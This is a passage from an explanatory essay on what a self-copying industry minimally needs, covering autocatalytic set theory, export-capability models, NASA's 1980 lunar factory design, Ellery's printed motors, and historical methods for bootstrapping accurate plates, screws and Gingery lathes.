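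Researchers have used this method to study how life's chemistry could have started. Goldford, Hartman and colleagues (2017), in *Remnants of an Ancient Metabolism without Phosphate*, left phosphate out of the starting materials and found that a connected part of metabolism could still run. An engineer could test a toolkit in the same way by leaving out a scarce metal. A later study, *Continuity between ancient geochemistry and modern metabolism enabled by non-autocatalytic purine biosynthesis*, started with simple compounds such as ammonia, sulfide and metals, and found a bottleneck at the purines, a family of molecules that includes ATP. Modern cells use ATP as fuel to make purines, so the problem is like that of a lathe that only a lathe can make. A simpler substitute solves both problems. When the researchers let simpler agents do ATP's job, the expansion continued to modern metabolism.

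Self-maintenance also has a counterpart. In 1971 the biologist Stuart Kauffman drew attention to sets of molecules that speed up one another's formation, and Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel later turned the idea into a formal theory. The theory divides things much as the recipes do. "Food" is freely available, reactions use up reactants, and catalysts help a reaction along and survive it. Steel, Hordijk and Smith (2012), in *Minimal autocatalytic networks*, define an autocatalytic set, or RAF, as a set of reactions that meets two conditions:

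- Its reactions can build all their own reactants, starting from the food.
- Each reaction has at least one catalyst that is either food or something the set can build.

RAF stands for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". A RAF reaction needs only one catalyst. Recipes often need several tools at once, but in the theory, a group of tools can count as a single compound catalyst.

The nine recipes in the table form a RAF with only ore and sand as food, because every input traces back to ore or sand and every tool is a product of some recipe. Yet production can't start from ore and sand alone, because every recipe needs a tool, and tools such as lathes don't form by themselves. The definition allows this because most chemical reactions do happen without a catalyst, only far more slowly.

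A stricter kind of set, the constructively autocatalytic set (CAF), suits industry better. It requires each reaction to have a catalyst already available when it first runs. *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* (2026) notes that every CAF is a RAF but not the reverse. For an industry, the RAF test shows whether a set of recipes could keep its tools in existence, and the CAF test shows whether the things at hand could start it. If the recipes pass only the RAF test, a seed has to supply whatever is missing.

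A food list long enough to sustain a real system can be much too short to start it. *Autocatalytic sets in E. coli metabolism* (Sousa, Hordijk and colleagues, 2015) analysed 1,826 reactions of a common gut bacterium and found that 1,787 of them form a RAF. With the full food list of 438 items, including ATP or an equivalent, the cell could build the whole set step by step. The researchers then cut the list as far as they could without shrinking the RAF, to 123 items. With those 123, only 434 of the reactions can be started step by step, because the other 1,353 depend on catalysts that the system would make only later.

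For example, the bacterium needs both vitamin B1 and the active form of vitamin B6 to make either one. Once it has both, it can keep making them, but it cannot start without them.

The network also shows that the number of jobs a tool does is a poor measure of its importance. PRPP is a catalyst in only one reaction, but removing it shrinks the RAF by 1,377 reactions. A designer who dropped the least used tools from a seed could lose most of the industry it was meant to build.

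However, the 98% figure overstates how self-sufficient the bacterium is. Only 42 of its 1,199 kinds of molecule act as catalysts in the study, partly because the researchers included in the food a generic catalyst called "Protein", which stands in for many different enzymes and covers 582 reactions. Assuming that this catalyst is already available is rather like assuming a workforce that can run any machine.

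### Seeds that work in stages

In *The hierarchical organization of autocatalytic reaction networks*, Peng, Linderoth and Baum (2022) looked for chemical systems that need a seed, meaning that they cannot start from food alone but can keep going on it after one dose of something else. They also required that the reactions could run in proportions that produce a surplus of every internal compound.

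In a database of 8,402 biochemical reactions, they found that 304 compounds could each start such a system without any other seed. Three of these gave access to 1,414 compounds, but each is a large molecule, with 21 carbon atoms, that is unlikely to appear by chance. The network could also start in two stages from simpler seeds. A compound with two carbon atoms starts a system of 301 compounds, and then two molecules with five and six carbon atoms give access to the rest.

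This is good evidence that a series of simple seeds can replace one complicated seed, at least in a network whose reactions are known. The workshop similarly uses an arm and chips to reach a chip line. But someone still has to deliver the later seeds, so an industry with no suppliers could use this method only if it started with those seeds or could find them nearby.

Peng and colleagues also distinguish seeds that the system later makes from seeds that it never makes. A seed of the second kind is harmless if the system needs it only once. A builder might use an imported jig to align the first lathe and never need another, because later lathes can align one another. The self-maintenance test should therefore cover only the tools that stay in use. Peng and colleagues stress that their systems are defined by the network's layout and may still fail in practice if the reactions run too slowly.

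### Why the smallest seed is hard to find

The pile method makes it easy to check a proposed seed and finishes quickly even for a list of many thousands of recipes. *Random autocatalytic networks* gives a similarly fast procedure for finding what can start from a given food set. Finding the largest RAF in a network is also easy.

Steel and colleagues proved that finding a smallest RAF is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all cases would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Sousa and colleagues proved a similar result for finding the smallest food set that sustains a given RAF. In *Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity*, Hordijk, Wills and Steel (2013) studied the problem closest to finding a smallest seed, which is to find the fewest reactions that must run once without a catalyst before a whole RAF can get going. This problem is also NP-hard. It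 is close to finding the fewest items in a seed because letting a reaction run once without a catalyst has the same effect as supplying its product at the start.

Shortcuts can miss the smallest seed. One shortcut is to start with every item and remove items for as long as the seed still works. In the ten-recipe workshop, a builder who removes the arm first can end with a furnace, a mill, a winder and chips. This seed works because the mill and winder make motors, and the mill makes an arm from motors and chips. It fails if any of the four items is removed. But the arm and chips alone also work, and the builder can't find that pair after removing the arm. Hordijk and colleagues saw the same effect when they reduced a model network of 2,044 reactions 100 times, removing reactions in random order. The irreducible RAFs that remained had from 33 to 57 reactions.

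The smallest seed may still be possible to find, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the random search on the bacterium returned 123 items every time. A very small seed is also easier to find than a medium-sized one. With 100 kinds of item there are about 10³⁰ possible seeds, but only 79 million have five items or fewer, and a computer could test them all. If 20 items have to come from a list of 1,000, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ combinations, which is far too many to test. Even then, a builder only needs a seed that is small enough, not the smallest one, and a single successful test proves that a seed works on the given recipes.

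In Kauffman's model, molecules are strings built from two letters, and chance decides which molecule catalyses which reaction. RAFs become likely once each molecule catalyses between one and two reactions on average. Steel and colleagues proved that small RAFs are unlikely at the point where RAFs first appear, so the first closed sets tend to be large. Hordijk and Kauffman (2022) found in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* that RAFs are also very likely in a model where new goods come from combining old ones.

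These results make it less surprising that an economy can be closed, but they are weak evidence about the smallest closed industry. Engineers choose tools for their versatility, and one lathe can serve hundreds of recipes, so a designed set could be far smaller than anything a random network would produce. The NASA test of whether a parts list ends is also weak evidence about the best design, because it uses an average.

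### Countries as toolkits

The best-known attempt to fit a model of this kind to real data uses countries' exports. In *The Network Structure of Economic Output*, Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011) treat each product as a set of required capabilities and each country as the set of capabilities it has. In their model, a country makes exactly those products for which it has every required capability.

The starting point was a pattern in exports. In 2000, Cameroon, Chile and the Netherlands each had about 15 million people. Out of 772 kinds of product, Cameroon exported 91, Chile 487 and the Netherlands 745. Cameroon's exports were also more common. An average of 87 other countries exported each one, compared with 41 for each Dutch export. Countries that make few products mostly make common ones, which more diversified countries make along with the rare ones. We would expect this pattern if rare products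 need more capabilities.

In the simplest version of the model there are N capabilities, and each product needs any given one with probability q. For each capability, a product is no obstacle if it doesn't need that capability, which has probability 1 − q, or if it needs it and the country has it. If the country has k of the N, the second probability is about q × k/N. Multiplying over all N capabilities gives the share of products that the country can make:

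share = (1 − q + q × k/N)ᴺ

Hausmann and Hidalgo consider a world of 50 capabilities in which the average product needs 30, so q is 0.6. The share of products a country can make is effectively zero with 5 capabilities or with 15. It is about 0.2% with 40, 4.5% with 45 and 55% with 49, so the last capability almost doubles output. They call the flat part of the curve the "quiescence trap", because a country there gains nothing by adding one more capability and so has no reason to try.

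The formula is an approximation that slightly overestimates the share of products a country can make. In this example, it gives 55% for a country that lacks exactly one capability, but only 40% of products don't need that capability. Each missing capability multiplies the exact share by 0.4, so the trap is, if anything, deeper than the formula implies.

They tested the model by fitting it to trade data, first for 129 countries and 772 products, then for 232 countries and 5,109 products. The best fits had 65 to 80 capabilities, with the average product needing roughly 11 to 21 of them. With 70 capabilities and q at 0.3, which is at the demanding end of that range, a country with half the capabilities could make about one product in 90,000.

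The model fits the link between variety and rarity well, but it predicts that countries are much more alike than they really are. It matches the actual spread only if each country gets its own probability of holding a capability, and with that many adjustable numbers, a good fit is weaker evidence for the model. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) revises Hidalgo's earlier picture. It finds that the most capable economies should specialise in difficult products and make a slightly narrower range than those just below them, so counting products is an imperfect way to measure capability.

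In their figure of 65 to 80, Hausmann and Hidalgo count only inputs that a country cannot easily import, and they merge any inputs that can replace one another. The count can leave out lathes and microchips, because a country can buy them abroad, but it may include ports, regulations and postal services. Hausmann and Hidalgo say they do not know what the capabilities are. The figure is not the size of a minimal toolkit, because an isolated industry would also have to make everything that countries import.

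The trap also depends on how a country acquires capabilities. In the model, they arrive more or less at random, and none helps to make another. A builder with a list of recipes can choose each tool for what it makes possible. Under the workshop's original nine recipes, adding chips to the arm and furnace allows nothing new to be made, adding a lathe allows motors, and adding both allows everything. The builder still needs complete sets, but knowing the recipes avoids collecting the wrong things. The part of the trap that remains is a long period of investment with little to show for it.

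### What a list of recipes leaves out

Nobody has a complete list of recipes, and a single omission can change the answer. The workshop needed a lathe in its seed until someone thought of making one by hand. Researchers studying early metabolism faced the same problem on a larger scale. ELSI, a research institute in Tokyo, reports that one team worked from a database of 12,262 known reactions. According to *Scientists uncover a multibillion-year epic written into the chemistry of life* (2024), the team needed only eight new reactions to connect simple geochemistry to modern biochemistry. Harrison Smith, a member of the team, cautioned that this does not prove that few reactions are missing.

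Modern industrial recipes use modern tools, so a list taken from today's factories leaves out old or slow methods and makes the smallest seed look too big. But written recipes also leave out steps that every experienced worker knows, which makes the seed look too small. It is hard to tell which error is larger without trying to build something.

Another problem is that the pile contains "a lathe" with no accuracy specified. One remedy is to list rough and precise lathes as different tools. If the arm can make only rough lathes and mills need precise ones, the seed of an arm and chips fails unless there is a recipe for making precise lathes with rough ones. The method still works when every tool has several grades, but the list grows quickly.

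Small failure rates compound over a long chain of steps. Hidalgo and Stojkoski describe an older model in which output depends on every step succeeding. With 100 steps, a producer who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of the products, and one who gets each right 95% of the time finishes 0.6%. Inspection between steps would help, since a factory can redo a bad part without scrapping the whole machine. But inspection takes time and needs instruments, which are also tools on the list.

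Some products also interfere with others. Furnace dust might ruin the chips, for example. The pile method assumes that adding things to the pile never prevents something else from being made. When that assumption fails, the order of work matters and the mathematics gets harder. *Random autocatalytic networks* proves that if molecules can block reactions as well as catalyse them, even deciding whether a network contains any RAF is NP-complete, and so as hard as the smallest-set problems.

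Skills fit the scheme least well, even though using a skill doesn't wear it out and a skill in the form of software takes almost no resources to copy. People and robots have skills to varying degrees and improve with practice, but in a recipe each skill is either present or absent. Hidalgo and Stojkoski replace this yes or no with a probability, which helps with averages over whole economies but is less useful to someone with a single robot. An arm that stacks sand into furnaces well may be very bad at scraping a lathe bed flat, so a list needs more than one entry for "arm" to show which of these jobs it can do.

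## The 1980 design for a factory that copies itself on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, the NASA team that defined closure spent about ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara in California trying to specify a whole factory in this way. NASA wanted to know whether a factory on the Moon could copy itself from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the team's two designs. The more detailed one is a 100-ton seed that would make another 100 tons of its own machinery each year.

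### From landing to a working factory

The seed lands as a single package. Robots climb out, set up a small solar array and three radio beacons, and level the ground. Five paving robots then melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs for the other machines. The finished seed is a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Two mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it, carry soil in and bring slag back out as landfill. The paving robots can later build on the landfill, so the factory can grow outwards.

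Inside, a chemical plant separates the soil into elements, a fabrication section turns these into parts, and an assembly section joins the parts into machines. The disc has two identical halves, each with all three sections. The team estimated these masses:

| Subsystem | Mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1.0 |
| Paving robots | 12.0 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
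| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22.0 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

The figure of 100 tons is a round number within this range, which is wide because the team scaled much of the equipment from earlier studies. The lowest estimate for parts fabrication, 137 kilograms, comes from a study of plants with human workers, so the upper end is a better guide for a robotic factory. The total excludes the plant that makes the electronics.

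The factory needs about 1.7 megawatts, but estimates range from 0.5 to 11.5, and the chemical plant accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. A circular roof 120 metres across receives about 15 megawatts when the Sun is overhead, so solar cells that convert 11% of the light would supply 1.7 megawatts. To supply 11.5, they would have to convert 75%, far more than any solar cell can. The chemical processes that use the most power would therefore need a larger roof, or mirrors to supply heat directly.

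The copying time of one year is a working year. In the study's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the Moon's two-week nights leave the solar roof dark half the time. Unpacking the seed takes another working year before copying starts.

The team estimated that the computers would need 16 billion bits (about 2 gigabytes) to run the factory and 272 billion bits (about 34 gigabytes) to describe it. A phone can now hold both. More than a third of the description is a map of the landing site. Another 100 billion bits describe the surfaces of a million parts, at 1,000 points per part and 100 bits per point. If the parts come in only a thousand kinds, as the team assumed, describing each kind once would take a thousandth of that.

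The team worried more about control than about memory. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledged that a factory running without people needed machine intelligence that did not exist in 1980, though they expected it within two or three decades. They designed around the problem where they could. For example, the radio beacons let a robot find its position without recognising rocks and craters through a camera.

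### Why 100 tons

The team chose 100 tons partly for convenience. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much on the Moon, and NASA's head, Robert Frosch, had already used the figure in public. It also fell within the range of earlier estimates, which were 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that copied only part of themselves and 433 tons for a self-copying interstellar probe. The team picked one year as a trial value for similar reasons. The mass estimates suggest that the two figures are compatible, but they don't show that 100 tons is the smallest possible seed or that a year is the shortest possible time.

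The team also had a technical reason not to make the seed much smaller. A factory can shrink in proportion only until some piece of equipment stops working well at a smaller size, and the team found many subsystems close to that point. For example, David Criswell, a specialist in lunar materials, estimated that the plant that dissolves lunar soil in acid could scale in proportion down to about a ton. The design has two of these plants, at 1.25 tons each, and they would reach that limit when the seed had shrunk to 80 tons.

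A factory with one chemical plant instead of two could weigh as little as 40 tons. In a smaller factory, the plant would still weigh a ton unless someone redesigned it, even though everything else shrank. The limit therefore comes from one chemical process and does not apply to factories in general.

### When the list of parts ends

By the team's test, a parts list ends only if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. If a design starts with N kinds and the average is m, the first round of additions brings N × m new kinds, the next N × m², and so on. The total is

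N / (1 − m)

With 1,000 kinds at the start, the total is 2,000 when m is 0.5, as in the earlier example, 10,000 when m is 0.9, and 100,000 when m is 0.99.

The final length of the list is very sensitive to m when m is close to one. Reducing m from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the list, from 10,000 kinds to 5,000. Designers can reduce m by using standard parts, because a new machine made of bolts, shafts and motors already on the list adds few new kinds.

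The formula assumes that m stays constant, which is probably too pessimistic. As the list gets longer, a new machine is more likely to need only parts already on it. But nobody on the team measured m for a real factory, so designers can use the criterion to see what to reduce, but not to predict how many kinds of part the lunar factory would need.

### How much soil a copy needs

The team had better data on materials. Industry in the United States commonly uses 84 elements. A lunar factory could in principle extract all of them, but some are so rare in lunar soil that Freitas and Gilbreath expected such a factory to take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. The team therefore looked for a shorter list. It started with the materials in the machines, added whatever the factory needed to make those, and repeated this for each addition until nothing new appeared. The final list had 18 elements,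 12 types of mineral and 11 other chemicals.

The plant gets most of its metal by dissolving the soil in hydrofluoric acid. The silicon boils off as a gas and the metals stay behind as salts, which the plant then separates. Sodium removes the fluorine from most of the salts, leaving pure metal. The plant recovers the acid and the sodium for the next batch.

The extraction ratio, R, is the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery. For a single element, let O be the mass of the element in a kilogram of machinery, I its mass in a kilogram of soil, and E the fraction that the plant recovers. A kilogram of soil then yields E × I kilograms of the element. A kilogram of machinery needs O kilograms, so

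R = O / (E × I)

The plant can extract every element in turn from the same soil, so the factory needs only as much soil as the element that requires the most. The factory's R is therefore the highest of the elements' individual ratios.

The team worked with lunar soil containing 13.2% iron, 20.4% silicon and 14.4 parts per million of copper, and assumed that the plant would recover 93% of each element. At those figures, each kilogram of a machine made of 50% iron, 49% silicon and 1% copper would need the iron from 4.1 kilograms of soil, the silicon from 2.6 and the copper from 747. The same 4.1 kilograms would supply both the iron and the silicon, which make up 99% of the machine. The copper would take about 180 times as much soil, because it is some 9,000 times rarer than iron.

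The team did this calculation for three mixtures of elements. The first matched US industrial consumption in the 1970s, and the second was a simpler average of the non-fuel materials Americans used in 1968. The third was the team's estimate of what the lunar factory would contain.

| Mixture | Elements | R for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |
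| Simpler US average | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |

All three pass 90% closure at an R of 2 to 14. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that supplying the remainder would take 10 to 1,000 times more soil, while Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a shorter account of the same factory, gave an upper figure of 10,000. The results in the table support 1,000 over 10,000, since even an increase in R from 2 to 2,984 is a factor of about 1,500. For the lunar factory, the increase is at most from 2 to 45. Both accounts conclude that it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10% than to extract it.

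The 93% recovery rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. The team applied it to every element for simplicity, but a plant is unlikely to recover copper at 14 parts per million as completely as it recovers iron. If it recovered only 10% of the copper, each kilogram of the example machine would require about 6,900 kilograms of soil instead of 747. Such losses would affect the 84-element mixture most because it contains the most rare metals. The advantage of a short list of elements is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

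The lunar factory depends on a few scarce elements, and hydrogen is the scarcest relative to what the factory needs. For its detailed budget the team used a trial R of 40, slightly below the 45 needed for full closure. At that rate the factory processes 4,000 tons of soil a year and gets at most 200 kilograms of hydrogen from it. Water takes 39% of this, ammonia 27% and sulphuric acid 10%. After all other uses, 5%, or 10 kilograms a year, remains to cover losses.

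A large leak could therefore stop the factory from copying itself. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested several remedies, including mining soil richer in hydrogen, copying more slowly and importing small amounts of hydrogen from Earth. A site with water ice might also help, since hydrogen would no longer be the limit if enough ice were within reach. Ellery, whose later work on printed motors began from the same NASA study, used a planned mission to extract water ice near the Moon's south pole as his starting point.

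### A million parts from four processes

Having the right elements does not guarantee that the factory can turn them into the right parts. In *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, the team estimated that industry uses about 300 distinct fabrication techniques and argued that four would probably be enough for the seed ("LMF" stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility):

- Plaster casting makes most of the shaped parts. A robot presses a pattern into wet plaster, or carves a mould by hand tool, and the factory fills it with molten aluminium.
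- Laser machining cuts, welds and smooths the parts that need more accuracy, perhaps one in ten.
- Vapour deposition builds up thin sheets of aluminium for solar cells and mirrors. A laser can slice the sheets into wire.
- Extrusion draws melted rock into threads, which insulate the wire.

The team assumed that an average part would weigh 0.1 kilograms, so a 100-ton factory would contain a million parts. To make them all in a year, one casting robot would have to prepare a mould about every 30 seconds. The team thought this feasible because the robot would have patterns for most parts and would seldom need to carve a mould.

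The assumed part weight was deliberately low, since car parts average about half a kilogram and aircraft parts about one. Heavier parts would mean fewer moulds. The estimate of a thousand kinds of part also assumes that the factory would contain an average of 1,000 copies of each. Because the estimate did not come from following a parts list to its end, it does not show that the list converges.

Proving parts closure would require listing every part in the seed, with quantities, and showing that the fabrication section could make them all within a year. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours even for a very simple system, and did not attempt it. Instead, it considered about two dozen general classes of part, such as screws, shafts, springs and pipes, and argued that a factory able to make every class could probably make the parts of most machines.

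This argument has two weaknesses. First, a class can include both easy and difficult parts. The plaster castings are accurate to about 0.1 millimetres over short distances and the laser to about 0.01 millimetres per centimetre, which is enough for many shafts, but good ball bearings have to be round to about a thousandth of a millimetre. The team's list has bushings (plain sleeves) but no ball bearings, so the machines would have to work without them. Second, the list includes gaskets, seals and hoses, and it is hard to see which of the four processes would make something flexible.

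The team conceded that it could not yet say whether the factory could make and assemble all the parts of its lasers. The lasers need carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium, and the team calculated that the soil would provide enough of all three. They also need very accurate mirrors. One adviser suggested that a laser could shape its own mirrors by sweeping its beam across a rough metal disc and removing more material near the centre, which would avoid the need for a separate mirror factory. The team added that lasers might not be the best choice and that it had included them mainly as an illustration.

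A separate plant makes the electronics. The appendix lists it at 7 tons and 20 kilowatts, but the main report lists it at only 3 tons. The four processes make mechanical parts, and the team did not show that these processes could make the machines inside the electronics plant, which is probably the largest gap in the design. A copy without a working electronics plant could run for a while on chips from its parent, but could not make chips for a copy of its own.

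Freitas and Gilbreath called the mass and power figures crude estimates and the whole design a proof of principle. They had not worked out the mass of each element in every machine. They also could not say exactly how the factory would obtain boron, which it needs for its electronics, because nobody knew what form boron takes on the Moon. The materials argument is still much stronger than the parts argument, because it relies on measured soil and known chemistry rather than on averages and classes of parts.

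### From the plan to printed motors

The team did not propose to send the factory to the Moon untested. It wanted NASA to begin with a robot on Earth and remove one kind of outside help at a time:

1. A robot builds a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy then does the same.
2. The robot also assembles other useful products.
3. It receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make its own parts.
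4. It receives only ore and soil.

The third stage is much harder than the first two because the robot needs machine tools, which it must also copy. The fourth stage adds the chemical plant. The robots that later copied themselves at Cornell and Johns Hopkins belong to the first stage, since people supplied the modules. The motor that Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian made largely from raw materials was a step towards the later stages.

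Progress has been slower than the team hoped. It expected that, with enough money, the automation for fabrication and assembly could be ready in 10 to 20 years. It pointed to a Japanese plant, due to open in late 1980, where robots would build other robots with about 100 supervisors. Automating a robot factory turned out to be easier than achieving closure, which also requires the factory to make its own machine tools, motors and chips.

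Freitas and Merkle returned to the design in 2004 and stressed how ambitious it was. Earlier studies of space industry had accepted some imports from Earth, but this design aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, meaning the factory would supply all its own, and it included a chip plant. It did not require full information closure, so people on Earth could still have helped to run it. However, Freitas was one of the original designers, and the 2004 account describes the goal without adding the missing parts list.

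Ellery took the opposite view of electronics and ruled out a chip foundry. He preferred vacuum tubes, which consist mainly of glass, nickel and a tungsten filament. He proposed to wire them into small neural networks, each built for one task, instead of a general-purpose computer. A circuit of two artificial neurons steered a small robot round obstacles. This shows that simple circuits can do useful work, but not that they can run a factory.

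Memory is a particular problem for this approach. Ellery would store programs in magnetic cores, small rings that each hold one bit. If each core weighed a tenth of a milligram, the cores needed to hold the 1980 description's 272 billion bits would weigh 27 tons, more than a quarter of the seed's weight. Leaving out the landing map and describing each kind of part only once would save nearly three quarters of that. A factory without chips would therefore need a much shorter description as well as simpler circuits.

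He chose materials on the same principle as the team's list of 18 elements, arguing that closure depends on using few materials, few kinds of part and few processes. The main materials are iron and its alloys. Electromagnets replace permanent magnets, which need rare-earth metals, and silicone replaces ordinary plastic because the Moon has little carbon. For wire he chose kovar, an alloy of 53% iron, 29% nickel and 17% cobalt, so that the factory would not have to extract aluminium.

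This simplifies the processing but makes the mining harder. If kovar made up 5% of the factory's mass, the cobalt alone would raise R to about 227 with the NASA team's assumed soil and recovery rate, five times the figure for the 1980 design. Ellery therefore planned to get nickel and cobalt from the remains of metallic asteroids that have struck the Moon, so his factory could not grow just anywhere on the Moon.

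He would also import sodium and chlorine as salt, although the 1980 design extracts both from the soil. The factory would need little salt because it would recycle both elements. He deliberately gave up full matter closure and regarded the dependence on imported salt as a safety measure, because the factories could multiply only as far as the salt people sent would allow.

*Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (Ellery, 2017) describes further progress on motors. Ellery's group had made motor cores from plastic filled with iron particles. It had also built a flat motor with a printed support and coils made by photolithography, which uses light to mark out a pattern. The next step was to combine the printed cores and coils in one motor. People still did the assembly, and the group had not yet printed any electronics.

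Ellery estimated in the same paper that a working prototype, similar to a RepRap but able to make its own motors and electronics, was six years away, which would have been 2023. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have built such a machine. Even if built, it would have started from prepared feedstock, which corresponds to the third of the NASA team's four stages.

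## Starting with too little and importing the rest

The NASA team and Ellery both tried to design a factory that could copy itself as soon as it was running. A seed that cannot yet copy itself can gain that ability only if its tools become more accurate, so a builder with crude tools needs a way to make parts more accurate than the machine that cuts them. Engineers had found several ways to do this by the early nineteenth century, and hobbyists still use some of them.

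### Flat plates and accurate screws

Much of the accuracy in a machine shop depends on a flat surface that serves as the reference for other measurements. But checking that a plate is flat seems to require another flat plate. According to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, engineers originally filed and lapped two pieces of iron until they fitted. This test is unreliable because a plate with a bulge fits perfectly against one with a matching hollow.

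A third plate solves the problem. Let *a* be the height of plate A's centre above its edges, so that *a* is positive for a bulge and negative for a hollow, and define *b* and *c* in the same way for plates B and C. Two plates fit if one bulges exactly as much as the other is hollow. If every pair fits, then

a = −b, a = −c and b = −c

Since *b* and *c* both equal −*a*, they equal each other. But *b* also equals −*c*, which is possible only if both are zero, and then *a* is zero too. So all three plates are flat, even though the builder started with nothing flat.

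This test can miss a twist like that of a propeller blade. If all three plates have the same twist, they fit together in every pairing as long as the builder always lines them up the same way. Giving one plate a quarter turn exposes the twist, and so does laying a straight-edge along the diagonals.

The skilled version of the three-plate method relies on marking and scraping, though people often describe it as rubbing the plates together. Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history, credits the Manchester engineer Joseph Whitworth with developing it in the 1830s. Holtzapffel's *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, part of a Victorian manual for metalworkers, gives the steps. The worker files three iron castings roughly flat, smears one with red pigment and oil, and presses it against another. The pigment marks the high spots, which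 the worker scrapes down. The worker then picks two plates that have errors in the same direction, reduces both equally until they fit, and tests them against the third. Finally, the worker swaps the plates' roles and repeats the cycle several times.

The accuracy comes from comparing the plates, not from the scraper, which is a hand-held blade. It can improve until the gaps are too small for the pigment to reveal. Holtzapffel warned that the last stages need increasing care or the plates will get worse again. He also advised putting one finished plate away as a standard, because copying a good plate is much less trouble than making three from nothing. A seed that includes one good plate therefore saves its builder a lot of work, but a builder without one can still make three from nothing.

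Screws are a harder problem. A screw-cutting lathe uses a guide screw to move the tool along the bar, so errors in the guide screw are copied into the new one. Henry Maudslay, a London engineer, found ways to reduce them in the early 1800s. Holtzapffel, in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, describes how Maudslay turned the guide screw end for end, used different parts of it, and sometimes coupled two guide screws with a link whose midpoint moved the tool. If one screw would put the tool 0.003 inches too far along and the other would put it 0.001 inches short, the midpoint is only 0.001 inches too far. Averaging helps when the screws have different errors, but an error they share is copied in full.

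In this way Maudslay made a seven-foot brass screw whose total length was off by less than a sixteenth of an inch. He then corrected the remaining error with a bent lever. One arm, ten times as long as the other, followed a slightly slanted bar, and the short arm moved the tool. To correct a sixteenth of an inch over the whole screw, he had to slant the bar by five eighths of an inch. The lever also reduced any mistake in setting the bar by a factor of ten, so an error of a hundredth of an inch moved the tool by only a thousandth.

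Maudslay and his friend Barton each made a 15-inch screw, using different methods. The two screws matched along their whole length, and both men considered them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined them under microscopes and found them full of errors. Some stretches of thread were coarser than others, and the angle of the thread varied. According to Holtzapffel, this led both men to try again, and they eventually succeeded. Better screws therefore depended on microscopes, which came from another trade. A builder can correct only errors that the available instruments can detect, so a seed needs a way to improve its measuring tools as well as its cutting tools.

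### A workshop that starts with a furnace

The American machinist David Gingery wrote a series of books on building a machine shop from scrap. The reader first builds a charcoal foundry for melting aluminium, then uses its castings to make a lathe. The reader then builds a shaper (which planes flat surfaces), a milling machine, a drill press, a dividing head for spacing holes and gear teeth evenly, and a brake for bending sheet metal. The order matters because each machine helps to make later ones. Gingery's lathe is a real version of the hand-scraped lathe that let the imaginary workshop start with only an arm and some chips.

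In *Gingery Lathe and Accessories* (vtsteam, 2013), a hobbyist in Vermont recounts building the lathe in 2002 and 2003 with no previous experience of machining. The metal came from more than 100 pounds of old engine pistons, melted in a furnace made from a popcorn tin lined with fireclay and sand. The lathe's bed is an aluminium casting topped with a steel slab, along which the tool slides. The builder spent about eight hours scraping the casting and the slab flat, using blue pigment to show the high spots and a four-foot carpenter's level as the straight-edge.

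Gingery's instructions assume that the builder's only mechanical aid is a hand drill, so they avoid operations that would normally need a lathe. For example, the builder casts small bearings around steel rods coated with candle soot, then knocks out the rods to leave smooth holes that need no boring. The builder makes the nut that drives the tool along the bed by casting zinc around threaded rod. The nut was too tight at first, but with use it and the rod wore each other to a good fit.

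The unfinished lathe also helps to complete itself. The builder sets up a temporary boring tool on the lathe's bed and uses it to bore the headstock, which will hold the spindle. Make's *Gingery metal lathe build* (2010) includes a Nebraska builder's photograph of a lathe turning the bar that would later be used to bore that lathe's tailstock. vtsteam remade some early parts more accurately once the lathe worked better, and called the process "recursive construction".

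Not every such trick creates new accuracy. The lathe also needs angle plates, which are L-shaped castings for holding work at a right angle. The builder bolts one rough plate to the lathe's rotating face and packs thin metal under it until its upright leg is square to the face. The builder then mounts a second plate on that leg, forming a Z, and cuts the second plate's free leg parallel to the face. Finally, the builder turns the pair over and uses the second plate to finish the first. vtsteam describes the results as truly square, but any error in the original packing passes into both plates. To find it, the builder could stand the finished plates back to back on a flat surface, where the gap would show twice the error of either plate. As with the three plates, the improvement comes from comparing the products.

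The lathe also depends on many things that the workshop did not make. fenn's *Minimum Materials costs for a Gingery lathe* lists about $220 of purchases, but warns that the list is incomplete and unrealistic. It assumes that the builder already has a complete woodworking shop. The 60 pounds of aluminium came free from a junk heap. The purchases include steel bar, a used half-horsepower motor, threaded rod, bronze bearings, drive belts, hard cutting bits, electronic calipers and more than 300 screws.

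These purchases include most of the parts that must be hard or accurate. The steel slab came from a rolling mill and needed only a few hours of scraping. The threaded rod already had a regular thread, so the builder did not have to repeat Maudslay's work, and the carpenter's level provided a straight line without the need for three plates. Even the scrap was valuable, because someone had already extracted the aluminium from ore and alloyed it for engines.

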